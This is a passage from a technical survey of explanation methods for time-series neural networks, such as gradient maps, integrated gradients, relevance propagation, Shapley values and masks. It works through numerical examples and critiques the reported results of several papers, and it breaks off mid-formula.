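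A simple calculation suggests how the same network could produce both maps. Each beat had about 188 readings, and each reading contributes its value divided by 188 to the mean. A map of those contributions is a scaled copy of the heartbeat, so it peaks where the heartbeat peaks, at the QRS complex. The mean may also have carried information unrelated to the heart's electrical activity, such as how long each beat lasted, because the beats had been padded to a fixed length.

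<br>

Vielhaben and colleagues note that a map over time may be more informative than one over frequency when the telling event is brief, such as a spike. But someone has to choose the units, such as time steps or frequencies, before seeing the explanation. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) and *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) both criticise existing methods for assuming that the evidence has a definite place in time, and offer methods that look for it among frequencies.

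### Effects that pass through later readings

Suppose a machine's temperature at one step partly determines its temperature at the next, so that $X_2 = 0.5X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A model forecasts the third temperature from $X_2$ alone. If a heater raises $X_1$ by one degree, $X_2$ rises by half a degree and the forecast changes. This is a mediated effect, because it reaches the forecast through another input. The direct effect, which is the change in the forecast when $X_1$ changes and all other inputs stay fixed, is zero here because the model doesn't use $X_1$.

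*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that common attribution methods confuse these two effects whenever a series is autocorrelated, that is, when its values depend on earlier ones. The paper sets two conditions for a good explanation. Two models that agree on all realistic data must get the same attributions, and an input must get zero attribution if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known.

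The main argument concerns marginal influence, which measures how far the expected output moves when one learns the value of a single input:

$$\Phi_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\Big|.$$

The function $f_1 = x_2$ ignores the first reading, while $f_2 = x_2 - x_1$ uses it. Learning that $X_1$ is one degree above its mean raises the expected value of $X_2$ by 0.5, so it raises the expected output of $f_1$ by 0.5 and lowers that of $f_2$ by 0.5. The average size of the change is the same, so $X_1$ gets the same score for both functions, and no cut-off can separate the function that uses it from the one that doesn't.

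The paper then tests eleven attribution methods on three linear functions of two readings:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2,\qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1,\qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

For $f_3$ the data follow $X_2 = \delta X_1$ without noise, so the bracketed term is always zero and $f_3$ makes the same predictions as $f_1$. Under the paper's conditions, $X_1$ should score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and more than zero for $f_2$.

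| Method | Score of $X_1$ for $f_1$ (should be 0) | For $f_2$ (should be above 0) | For $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
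| WinIT, FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four methods alter or remove inputs, the next four use gradients, and the last three try to keep the altered series realistic. The first eight all give $X_1$ a positive score for $f_3$. The paper describes the last three as the most promising because they do not assign influence where there should be none. But WinIT and FIT also miss the real influence in $f_2$, so they do no better here than a method that always returns zero.

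These results support the argument less than the paper claims. They come from hand-written linear functions of two readings, not trained networks. The paper also states a theorem that SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, gives $X_1$ a nonzero score in a chain like that of $f_1$, under either way of treating hidden inputs. But KernelSHAP scores 0.00 there, as Chen and colleagues' formula predicts. For a linear model, an input's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the mean, and $f_1$ gives $X_1$ a weight of zero. The theorem's argument works only for observational values. The gradient methods also score 0.00 on $f_1$, so only one of the eleven methods, ShapTime, clearly shows the confusion of direct and mediated effects. The paper counts TS-MULE's score of 0.01 as a failure but counts the same score as a success for Dynamask on $f_2$.

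The $f_3$ example has a deeper problem, because the paper draws an edge from an input to the forecast only if that input still matters once the others are known. When $X_2$ is an exact multiple of $X_1$, each can be calculated from the other, so neither has an edge and, by this definition, the forecast depends on nothing. The same ambiguity arises with the two identical inputs. A nonzero score for $X_1$ is also not clearly a mistake, since $f_3$ does contain $x_1$. Corrupting the first sensor reading would change the output of $f_3$ but not that of $f_1$. An engineer worried about faulty sensors would want the explanation to show that difference, but the paper's first condition forbids it from doing so.

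An input that affects the prediction through later inputs may also deserve credit for that indirect effect. If early overheating raised every later temperature, it may be the most useful explanation for an operator who asks why the model predicts a failure. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides an input's contribution into direct and indirect effects, but this requires knowing what causes what. The temperatures at steps 1 and 2 may be correlated because the first influenced the second, or only because a hot day raised both. In the second case, cooling the machine at step 1 would leave step 2 unchanged. Both cases can produce the same correlation, so neither the recorded data nor the network's weights are enough to tell them apart.

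### What a cardiologist can do with sample 137

Even if an attribution map avoided all these problems, it would still identify moments by sample number. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, object to explanations such as "sample 137 was important", much as De Felice and colleagues object to "timestep 47". A cardiologist needs to know where in the heartbeat a sample falls, but its number only gives its position in the file. In a recording with 500 samples a second, sample 137 is about 0.27 seconds after the start. If the technician had started recording a tenth of a second earlier, the same moment in the same heartbeat would have been sample 187.

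Cardiologists divide the ECG trace of a heartbeat into named waves. The P wave shows the heart's upper chambers activating, the QRS complex shows the lower chambers activating, and the T wave shows the lower chambers recovering. Menadjiev and colleagues mark two samples in one beat that have the same height but belong to different regions of the trace, so a sample's value alone doesn't show which event in the heart produced it.

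A wave also has properties, such as width, that no single sample has. At 500 samples a second, a 120-millisecond QRS complex spans 60 samples, and its width depends on where the first and last samples fall. A network that measures this width might be most sensitive to the samples at the two edges, where the voltage is low. A cardiologist who didn't know the network measures width could mistake highlights at those edges for noise. Suspecting noise would be reasonable, since Menadjiev and colleagues, citing a 2020 benchmark by Ismail and others, describe maps of single time steps as unstable.

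Menadjiev and colleagues respond by scoring whole regions, so the cardiologist might learn that the QRS complex mattered. She would still need to know which of its properties mattered. A tall QRS complex is a sign of left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, while a wide one can point to a dangerous rhythm. The height that counts as abnormal also depends on the patient's age and sex, which do not appear in the signal.

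## Tracing influence through gradients

The software that trains a network uses the chain rule to compute how the loss changes with each weight. The same rule can be extended back to the input to compute how the output changes when one reading changes slightly. Many attribution methods start from this derivative and differ mainly in what they do with it.

### The influence tracer in TSViz

Siddiqui and colleagues compute an attribution map in four steps. A forward pass runs the series through the network and stores every activation. A backward pass then goes from the output to the input and multiplies by the derivative of each layer on the way. For a filter, that derivative consists of its weights. For the step that replaces negative values with zero, it is 0 where the value was negative and 1 where it was positive. For a pooling layer, it is 1 for the value that the layer kept and 0 for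 the one it discarded. The third step takes the absolute value of the resulting derivative of the output $y$ with respect to each reading $x_j$, and the fourth rescales these values to run from 0 to 1:

$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\right|,\qquad I_j^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{I_j - \min_k I_k}{\max_k I_k - \min_k I_k}.$$

Suppose a tiny network outputs the sum of the spike filter's activations, and the filter has weights −1, 2, −1. For the readings 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5, the filter is active only over 5, 9, 5.

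| Reading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the output | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After scaling | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The derivatives show that the network compares the 9 with its neighbours, since raising either neighbour would lower the output. Taking the absolute value removes that information. A filter with weights 1, 2, 1 and a constant of −26 is also active only over 5, 9, 5 and produces the same map, but it detects a high temperature averaged over three readings, while the first filter detects a spike. An engineer deciding whether a machine is overheating or a sensor is faulty would need to know which of these patterns the network detected.

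Scaling removes the absolute size of the influences, so the map would look the same if the output were a thousand times less sensitive to every reading. Scaling also exaggerates small differences. Influences of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the map can show strong contrast even when the network relies about equally on thousands of readings.

### Confident predictions

With $p$ for the anomaly classifier's probability and $z$ for its logit, the chain rule gives

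$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.04 at $p = 0.9576$ (the probability that the network assigned to one anomalous series), and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. As the network becomes certain, every influence shrinks towards zero, so the most confident alarms have the smallest gradients. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that influences shrink this way for the sigmoid and for the softmax, which turns the logits of several classes into probabilities.

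For a single sigmoid output, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every reading, so scaling cancels it, and the scaled map at $p = 0.999$ has the same shape as a map of the logit. The scaled map disappears only when $p$ rounds to exactly 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the logit passes about 17. Every derivative then becomes 0, and the scaling formula divides zero by zero. Unscaled influences shrink well before that. If someone averages them over many series, a prediction at 50 per cent counts 250 times as much as one at 99.9 per cent with the same logit gradients.

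Siddiqui and colleagues suggest dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before computing the probabilities. At $p = 0.999$, a temperature of 2 raises the factor from 0.001 to 0.015. But they advise keeping $T$ very close to 1, because dividing by $T$ also shrinks the derivatives. A temperature of 1.1 raises the factor only to 0.0017. Munir and colleagues added a penalty on large values just before the sigmoid to the training loss. This prevents extreme confidence, but it requires training a new network, so the method can't be used to explain one already running in a factory.

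The simplest remedy is to differentiate the logit instead of the probability. This removes the factor and needs no retraining. But with several classes, a reading that raises every logit equally has a large influence on each logit and none on the probabilities. Taking the gradient of the difference between two classes' logits avoids this problem. It also matches a question people have, such as why the network chose one heart rhythm over another.

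### What a derivative at one point misses

Differentiating the logit does nothing about flat regions inside the network. Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, although the output would fall to 0 if $x$ did. A gradient map would leave this reading blank.

Siddiqui and colleagues had a related problem with their network for forecasting internet traffic. It had two input channels, the traffic and its change from one step to the next. The influence map for one recorded series made the second channel look unimportant. But when they started from a random series and adjusted it by gradient descent until the network gave a chosen forecast, most of the adjustment went into that channel. An adversarial attack, which could move each value by at most 0.1, also changed the second channel the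 most and shifted one forecast from −0.98 to −0.28. The attack is weaker evidence because it moves a value by the same step whether its gradient is large or tiny. The random-start experiment used steps proportional to the gradient, so it suggests that the second channel matters more at some inputs than the map implied.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replace the derivative at one point with an average along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $r$, which stands for the absence of a signal, to the actual input $x$. As Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, explain, the method multiplies that average by the reading's distance from the baseline. With $g_i$ for the derivative of the output with respect to reading $i$, the attribution is

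$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(r + t\,(x - r)\big)\,dt.$$

In practice a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a few dozen points and averaging.

For the example at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Multiplying its average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the whole path lies in the flat region, so the attribution is 0. Both results are correct, because the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, a property called completeness. The output at 2 is 1 higher than the output at 0 and equal to the output at 1.5. An integrated gradient therefore explains how the output differs from the output at the baseline, so anyone who reads the map needs to know the baseline.

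### Why zero is rarely neutral

Zhao and colleagues report that the baseline is usually all zeros or the mean of the input samples. Zeros are a poor baseline when zero is a meaningful measurement. For example, a stopped heart produces a flat line at zero volts in an ECG, and a temperature reading of zero degrees means that a machine is cold.

The choice of units can change the attribution map. For the readings 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5 in degrees Celsius, the spike network's integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 are 0, 0, −5, 18, −5, 0, which add up to the output of 8. In kelvins, with 273 added to every reading, the output is still 8, but the three nonzero attributions become −278, 564 and −278. With a baseline of 5 °C at every step, the machine's ordinary temperature, the spike's attribution is 8 and its neighbours' are 0. This map is easier to read, but it hides the network's comparison of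 the spike with its neighbours.

Many analysts standardise a signal first, so that zero means the average. This removes the dependence on units, but any reading that equals its baseline still gets an attribution of exactly 0, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - r_i$. If a network recognises a missed heartbeat by a stretch of average voltage where a beat should be, the map will be blank over that stretch.

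Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) add two objections in *TIMING*. First, with a zero baseline, every point on the path is a shrunken copy of the signal. Halfway along, 5, 9, 5 has become 2.5, 4.5, 2.5. The pattern never breaks, so the gradients don't show what happens when it does. Second, the shrunken copies may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the gradients there mean little. Their method keeps randomly chosen segments of the series at their recorded values while the rest shrinks to zero, and averages over many such choices, but it loses completeness.

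They tested it on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-III patient records. They set readings to zero one at a time, starting with the one that had the largest attribution, and added up the sizes of all the changes in the predicted probabilities. Over the first 50 readings, their method scored 0.366, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342, and the best of the newer methods designed for time series scored 0.204. The improvement over integrated gradients nearly vanished (0.177 against 0.172) when they replaced readings with averages instead of zeros, which suggests that part of the gain came from using zero in both the method and the test. On data from a boiler, however, their method scored much higher with either replacement.

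The same experiments show why the sign of an attribution matters. When Jang and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of readings with the largest absolute integrated gradients all at once, 97.4 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the readings by signed attribution and removed the most positive 10 per cent, only 85.5 per cent stayed the same. In the first case, readings that supported the prediction and readings that opposed it had partly cancelled each other out. Their running total of changes is meant to avoid this cancellation, but they acknowledge that a method could inflate the total by alternating positive and negative readings.

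### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides up the output itself instead of multiplying derivatives. As Vielhaben and colleagues describe it, each unit $j$ has a relevance $R_j$ and passes it to the units below in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, usually its activation times the connecting weight. If two units contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constants absorb.

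The division produces very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 18 and −17.9 would turn a relevance of 1 into 180 and −179. To avoid this, one common rule adds a small number to the denominator, and another counts only positive contributions. Different rules give different maps of the same prediction. The simplest rule also fails on the flat function above. At $x = 2$ the function's hidden unit is inactive, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant and $x$ receives no relevance.

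For a linear model without constant terms, relevance propagation, integrated gradients from zero, and the gradient multiplied by the input all give the same attributions. In deeper networks they diverge. Vielhaben and colleagues compared attribution methods on a network that recognises spoken digits, starting from silence and adding the time points with the highest attributions first. A score of 1 would mean that the network gave the correct digit a probability of 1 from the start. Relevance propagation scored 0.73, the plain gradient 0.51 and integrated gradients 0.34. When they added frequencies instead of time points, integrated gradients rose to 0.60 and the plain gradient fell to 0.36. One possible reason is that adding a few complete frequencies to silence can produce a recognisable sound, while adding a few isolated samples doesn't.

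### From time steps to frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and the inverse transform rebuilds the readings from those waves. Vielhaben and colleagues put the inverse transform in front of a trained network as an extra layer. The combined network takes wave amplitudes as its input and makes the same predictions as before, so nobody has to retrain it. The chain rule then carries the gradient one layer further:

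$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k} = \sum_n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\,\frac{\partial x_n}{\partial A_k},$$

where $A_k$ is the amplitude of wave $k$. The last factor is the height of that wave at time $n$.

For the sine wave sampled at eight points, the derivatives of the test score are the heights of the reference wave, so this sum is the same calculation as the frequency test. It equals 4 for one cycle and 0 for two. Since the amplitude is 1, the one-cycle wave receives the whole score when the baseline is 0.

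The Fourier transform of the map over time shows how influence rises and falls, not which of the signal's frequencies have influence. For the eight-point wave, the map over time is 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5. This goes through two cycles, so its transform has peaks at zero and two cycles but none at one, the only frequency in the signal. *Right on Time* (2024) transforms the map after changing integrated gradients to multiply by the absolute distance from the baseline. In this example, the change restores the peak at one cycle but also produces a smaller one at three cycles, a frequency the signal does not contain.

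Vielhaben and colleagues also showed that a frequency map can reveal a classifier's flaw. They added low-pitched noise to every recording of a spoken "zero" and trained a network on the resulting dataset. The network learned to rely on the noise and classified 98 per cent of noisy recordings as zero, whichever digit the person spoke. Its map over time differed from that of a normal network only in giving some relevance to the silent beginning and end. The frequency map put the relevance between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was. The plain gradient is a poor choice for frequency maps because it can be large for a frequency that is absent from the signal. In the test with four known frequencies, it put only 51 per cent of its positive attribution on the right ones, while the other three methods all reached 94 per cent.

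Kechris and colleagues extend integrated gradients to any transform that a program can invert and differentiate, including those that use complex numbers. For the Fourier transform, they show that their method gives the same results as integrated gradients with the extra layer from Vielhaben and colleagues, so its main advantage is that it works with more transforms. It also allows more specific baselines, such as the same recording with one component filtered out.

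They first checked the method on a small hand-built network with one filter that passes low frequencies and another that passes high ones. The frequency map correctly highlighted 1 Hz for a slow wave and 4 Hz for a fast one. They then applied the method to three existing models.

The first estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist, whose signal mixes the pulse with arm movement. The attributions fell on the pulse frequency and twice that frequency in an example where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, but on frequencies unrelated to the heart in another where it was off by 27. Across 15 people, removing the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while removing the top 3 per cent of time points changed it by 10. That comparison is uneven because each frequency runs through the whole recording. But removing random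 frequencies changed the estimate by only 9 beats per minute, so the ranking must have picked out frequencies that the network used.

The second model detects epileptic seizures from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode records a mixture of brain activity and muscle noise, so Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into statistically independent sources. Removing the source with the highest attribution changed the seizure probability by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for a random source. When they kept only the top source, the probability changed by 0.07.

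The third is TimesFM, a general forecasting model, which they applied to an artificial series with a rising trend and a seasonal pattern. For a distant forecast, the attributions to the trend and the season differed from their true values by 21 and 5 per cent respectively. They conclude that the model underestimates the trend. This is plausible, but a nonlinear model need not forecast the two parts separately, and completeness guarantees only that the two attributions add up to the change in the forecast.

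Kechris and colleagues found that no transform was best for every dataset they compared, and they warn that a badly chosen one can produce a clean but misleading map. Even with a suitable transform, one must still choose an attribution method. Frehr and colleagues extended relevance propagation to wavelets, short waves that mark both a time and a frequency. They also tested it with windowed Fourier transforms on artificial telephone tones mixed with distracting frequencies. In that test, 84 per cent of its two highest-ranked locations were correct, compared with 97 per cent for a mask they optimised separately for each signal. On recordings of speech and sleep, its attributions changed less than those of the other methods when they added a little noise to the input, but no method did best on every measure.

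### Attention weights

An attention weight only shows how much of a time step's value vector enters an average in one layer. The step's contribution to that average also depends on the value, so a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 adds 0.5. In later layers, the vector at step 31 already contains information from other steps, so even a large contribution from that position need not come from the reading at step 31. Because attention weights are never negative and sum to one, a weight of 0.6 on step 31 can be mistaken for 60 per cent of the reason for a prediction. Zhao and colleagues accordingly class attention-based models as inherently interpretable. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradients, and that very different weights could give nearly the same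 prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its weights together with everything else, so substituting other weights for one prediction proves little. They added that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. Neither side's results support reading the weights as contributions without further tests.

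## Tracing influence by removing parts of the input

Occlusion removes part of the input, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. It needs only the network's outputs, not its derivatives, so it also works for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees, and for models that a company offers only as an online service.

Suppose a detector outputs 1 if at least one of two windows contains a pulse, and both do. Removing either pulse leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, so both windows score 0, although the pulses are the only reason for the output. If the detector instead requires both pulses, removing either one lowers the output to 0, so each window scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

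When a network averages duplicate inputs, occlusion misses only part of their influence. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on two noisy copies of one signal and six channels of pure noise. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, their separate occlusion scores added up to 50 per cent of the effect of removing both. A short calculation gives the same figure. If the forecast is the average of two copies that both equal the correct value $y$, replacing one copy with zero halves the forecast and causes a squared error of $y^2/4$. Replacing both causes an error of $y^2$, so the two separate effects add up to half the joint effect.

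### Sharing the credit

Shapley values take combinations into account. In the language of game theory, each part of the input is a player and a set of parts is a coalition. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

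The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the detector that needs only one pulse, restoring the first window raises the output from 0 to 1, and restoring the second adds nothing. In the reverse order, restoring the second window raises the output and restoring the first adds nothing. Each window therefore has a Shapley value of one half, and the two values add up to the output. In the test with two noisy copies, the pair's Shapley values added up to 104 per cent of its joint effect.

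For the detector that needs both pulses, each window also has a Shapley value of one half, because the window added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and each window is second in half of the orderings. An engineer therefore can't tell from Shapley values alone whether one pulse would have been enough. Occlusion scores distinguish the two cases, since they are both 0 when one pulse is enough and both 1 when both pulses are needed.

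The exact calculation needs the network's output for every coalition, and $n$ parts form $2^n$ coalitions. A machine series of 150 numbers would take about $10^{45}$ runs of the network. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of $2^{336}$, or about $10^{101}$, for a weather forecaster that takes in 24 hourly readings of 14 quantities.

Grouping the readings makes the calculation possible. Cutting the 50 time steps of a machine series into ten windows leaves only 1,024 coalitions. WindowSHAP, which Nayebi and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups neighbouring time steps this way. TimeSHAP, a 2021 method by Bento and colleagues for recurrent networks, can score time steps, channels or single readings, and reduces the number of model runs by merging the distant past into one player. But a window's score doesn't show which of its readings mattered, and a window boundary may cut a QRS complex in half.

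Zhao and colleagues treat each reading as a separate player and estimate its Shapley value by sampling. They start with every reading removed, restore the readings one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes the result. They then repeat this in the reverse order. For 336 readings, one order takes 337 runs and gives one estimate for every reading. In a test where only steps 8 to 10 of one channel and steps 16 to 18 of another affected the target, three random orders and their reverses gave centres of influence of 9.4 and 16.4, close to the true 9 and 17. A method that groups channels and stretches of time gave 13.0 and 11.5.

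This makes Shapley values for single readings practical on small inputs, but an ECG with 60,000 numbers would still need 120,002 runs for one pair of orders. The extra detail may also be of limited use, because most of the profiles over time were nearly flat on real weather, electricity and exchange-rate data. Unlike most attributions, the scores measure each reading's effect on the forecast's error, so an engineer can compute them only after the true outcome is known.

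### Masks and shifted predictions

Another way to avoid trying every coalition is to search for a single good mask. Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, assigns each reading a number between 0 and 1 and blurs readings with lower numbers more strongly into their neighbours. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers so that the network's output stays close to the original while the mask keeps only a chosen share of the readings. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the mask between time steps. For the detector that needs only one pulse, keeping either pulse is enough, so the pulse that the mask highlights may depend on where the search started.

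FIT, from *What Went Wrong and When?* (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2020), scores new readings by how much of the change in a prediction they explain. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. For a set $S$ of the readings that arrive at time $t$, the score is

$$\text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1},\, x_{S,t})\big).$$

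Suppose new readings raise the predicted probability of a machine failure from 0.1 to 0.9. If we keep only the new temperature and use a generative model to fill in the other new readings, the probability is 0.7. The divergence between the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 is 1.76, and between 0.9 and 0.7 it is 0.12. The temperature's score is the difference, 1.64, so it accounts for most of the shift. FIT scores a reading only at the step when it arrives, so it misses effects that appear later. WinIT, its 2023 successor, extends the calculation over a window of later steps.

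### Keeping only what the prediction needs

TimeX++, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learns masks, but it derives its objective from the information bottleneck. This principle treats an explanation as a compressed version $X'$ of the input $X$ that still determines the prediction $Y$:

$$\min_{X'}\; I(X; X') - \alpha\, I(X'; Y).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours an explanation that keeps little of the input, the second favours one that preserves the prediction, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

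Mutual information is impractical to compute for long signals. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), which extends TimeX++, replaces it with quantities that a network can learn from. One network gives each reading a probability of being kept and samples a mask from these probabilities. The method then combines the kept readings with background noise drawn from the dataset. A second network, the generator, turns this mixture into a smoother series, which is passed to the network under study. The training loss grows if the prediction changes, if the generated series differs from the mixture, or if the distribution of generated series differs from that of the mixtures. A further penalty favours masks made of continuous stretches.

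The substitute for $I(X;X')$ compares each reading's probability $\pi$ of being kept with a preset value $r$:

$$\pi \ln\frac{\pi}{r} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}.$$

Zheng and colleagues say this term makes the mask sparse, but it doesn't favour short explanations at their default value for attribution, $r = 0.5$. With that value, the penalty is 0.69 for a reading the mask is certain to keep or certain to drop, and zero for one it keeps with probability one half. With $r = 0.1$, which they use for a second kind of explanation, the penalty is 2.30 for a reading the mask is certain to keep and 0.11 for one it is certain to drop.

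The generator could also pass information about the masked readings to the network, because it receives the whole original series and only the penalties discourage this.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic datasets and one ECG dataset where the relevant readings are known. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every relevant reading ranks above every irrelevant one.

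| Dataset | Dynamask | WinIT | Integrated gradients | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.220 | 0.507 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.576 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.314 | 0.281 | 0.330 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.869 | 0.947 |
| ECG | 0.328 | 0.305 | 0.418 | 0.660 |

For a transformer, TimeX++ scored highest on all five datasets, ahead of its predecessor TimeX, and integrated gradients beat both Dynamask and WinIT on all five. But when Zheng and colleagues explained a convolutional network on FreqShapes, integrated gradients scored 0.991 and TimeX++ 0.913. The main practical advantage of TimeX++ is speed. After a few minutes of training, it explained the boiler dataset about 4,000 times faster than Dynamask, which searches for a new mask for every series.

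The altered series were also more realistic, at least on synthetic data. On SeqComb-UV, the divergence from the original data was 0.060, compared with 0.399 when zeros replaced the hidden readings and 0.325 when averages did. On LowVar, the improvement was small (0.538, compared with 0.597 and 0.571).

The 2026 extension adds counterfactual explanations, which show how a series would have to change for the network to predict another class. The mask limits where the changes may occur. On ECGs, TimeX++ changed the prediction to the target class in 85 per cent of cases while altering 8 per cent of the readings. CoMTE, an older method that copies stretches from other recordings, succeeded every time but altered all the readings. However, the changes TimeX++ made were larger overall, with a size of 0.767 compared with 0.380 for CoMTE. A cardiologist would need to check whether the altered heartbeats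 are possible.

### What to put in the gap

A network with 60,000 inputs needs 60,000 numbers, so every removal method has to replace the readings it removes with other numbers. For example, the spike network outputs 8 for the readings 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5. Removing the 9 means putting another number in its place.

| Replacement for the 9 | Output | Score of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0, a flat line at zero | 10 | −2 |
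| 5.67, the mean of the series | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| 7, one possible draw of random noise | 4 | 4 |
| 5, a straight line between the neighbours | 0 | 8 |
| 9, a value generated from recordings of faulty machines | 8 | 0 |

Replacing the spike with zero makes it seem like evidence against a spike, because the zero creates a dip and the filter is active on both sides of it. The reading seems irrelevant if the replacement comes from a generator trained on machines that spike at this moment. All five scores are correct, but each compares the reading with a different alternative. Integrated gradients depend on their baseline in the same way.

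The effect on trained networks can be just as large. Zheng and colleagues replaced the 10 per cent of readings that TimeX++ ranked highest in recordings of brain activity and measured how well the network could still pick out epileptic seizures. They scored the network by the probability that it ranks a random seizure recording above a random other recording, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.845 when the readings were replaced with averages and 0.355 when they were replaced with zeros. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to rank the recordings in the wrong order, which suggests that the zeros did more than remove evidence. Replacing randomly chosen readings gave a score of about 0.94 with either averages or zeros.

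The replacement also affects which method seems best. In the same experiment, Dynamask scored better than TimeX++ with averages (0.816 against 0.845, where lower is better), but the gap was about as large as the variation between runs. With zeros, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.361 and 0.355. In *TempShap*, rankings by Shapley value beat rankings by occlusion in 26 of 27 runs when averages replaced the deleted readings. Zhao and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared when they estimated the replacements from the remaining readings. Their evidence therefore supports using Shapley values to share credit between duplicates, but does not show that they generally give better rankings.

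### Named regions and a generator

GRAIL, the October 2026 preprint by Menadjiev and colleagues, changes both what is removed and what replaces it. It first divides a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and stretches of background, using a cardiologist's annotations if they exist. It then describes each region by a few named features. The general-purpose set is the region's level, trend and spread, and the height and position of its main peak.

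To remove a feature, GRAIL draws another value for it from a reference group, by default recordings of normal cases, and redraws the region to match. It does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, conditioned on the eight samples on either side so that the new stretch joins smoothly with the rest of the signal. The value of a coalition is the average logit over several redrawings. When GRAIL restores a feature, it reuses the same random numbers, so that the change in the logit reflects the feature and not a new random draw.

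Ordinary Shapley values would give too much weight to regions with more features. Suppose GRAIL describes the QRS complex by two features and the T wave by one, and the network outputs 1 if any of the three is present. By symmetry, each feature gets 1/3, so the QRS complex gets 2/3 only because it has two features. GRAIL instead uses Owen values, which average only over orders of adding features that keep each region's features together. Four of the six possible orders do so, and the T wave comes first in two of them, so it gets 1/2. The two QRS features get 1/4 each, which gives the two regions equal weight, as would happen with any number of features per region.

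A few features can't reproduce a heartbeat exactly. The residual,

$$\rho = f(x) - v(N),$$

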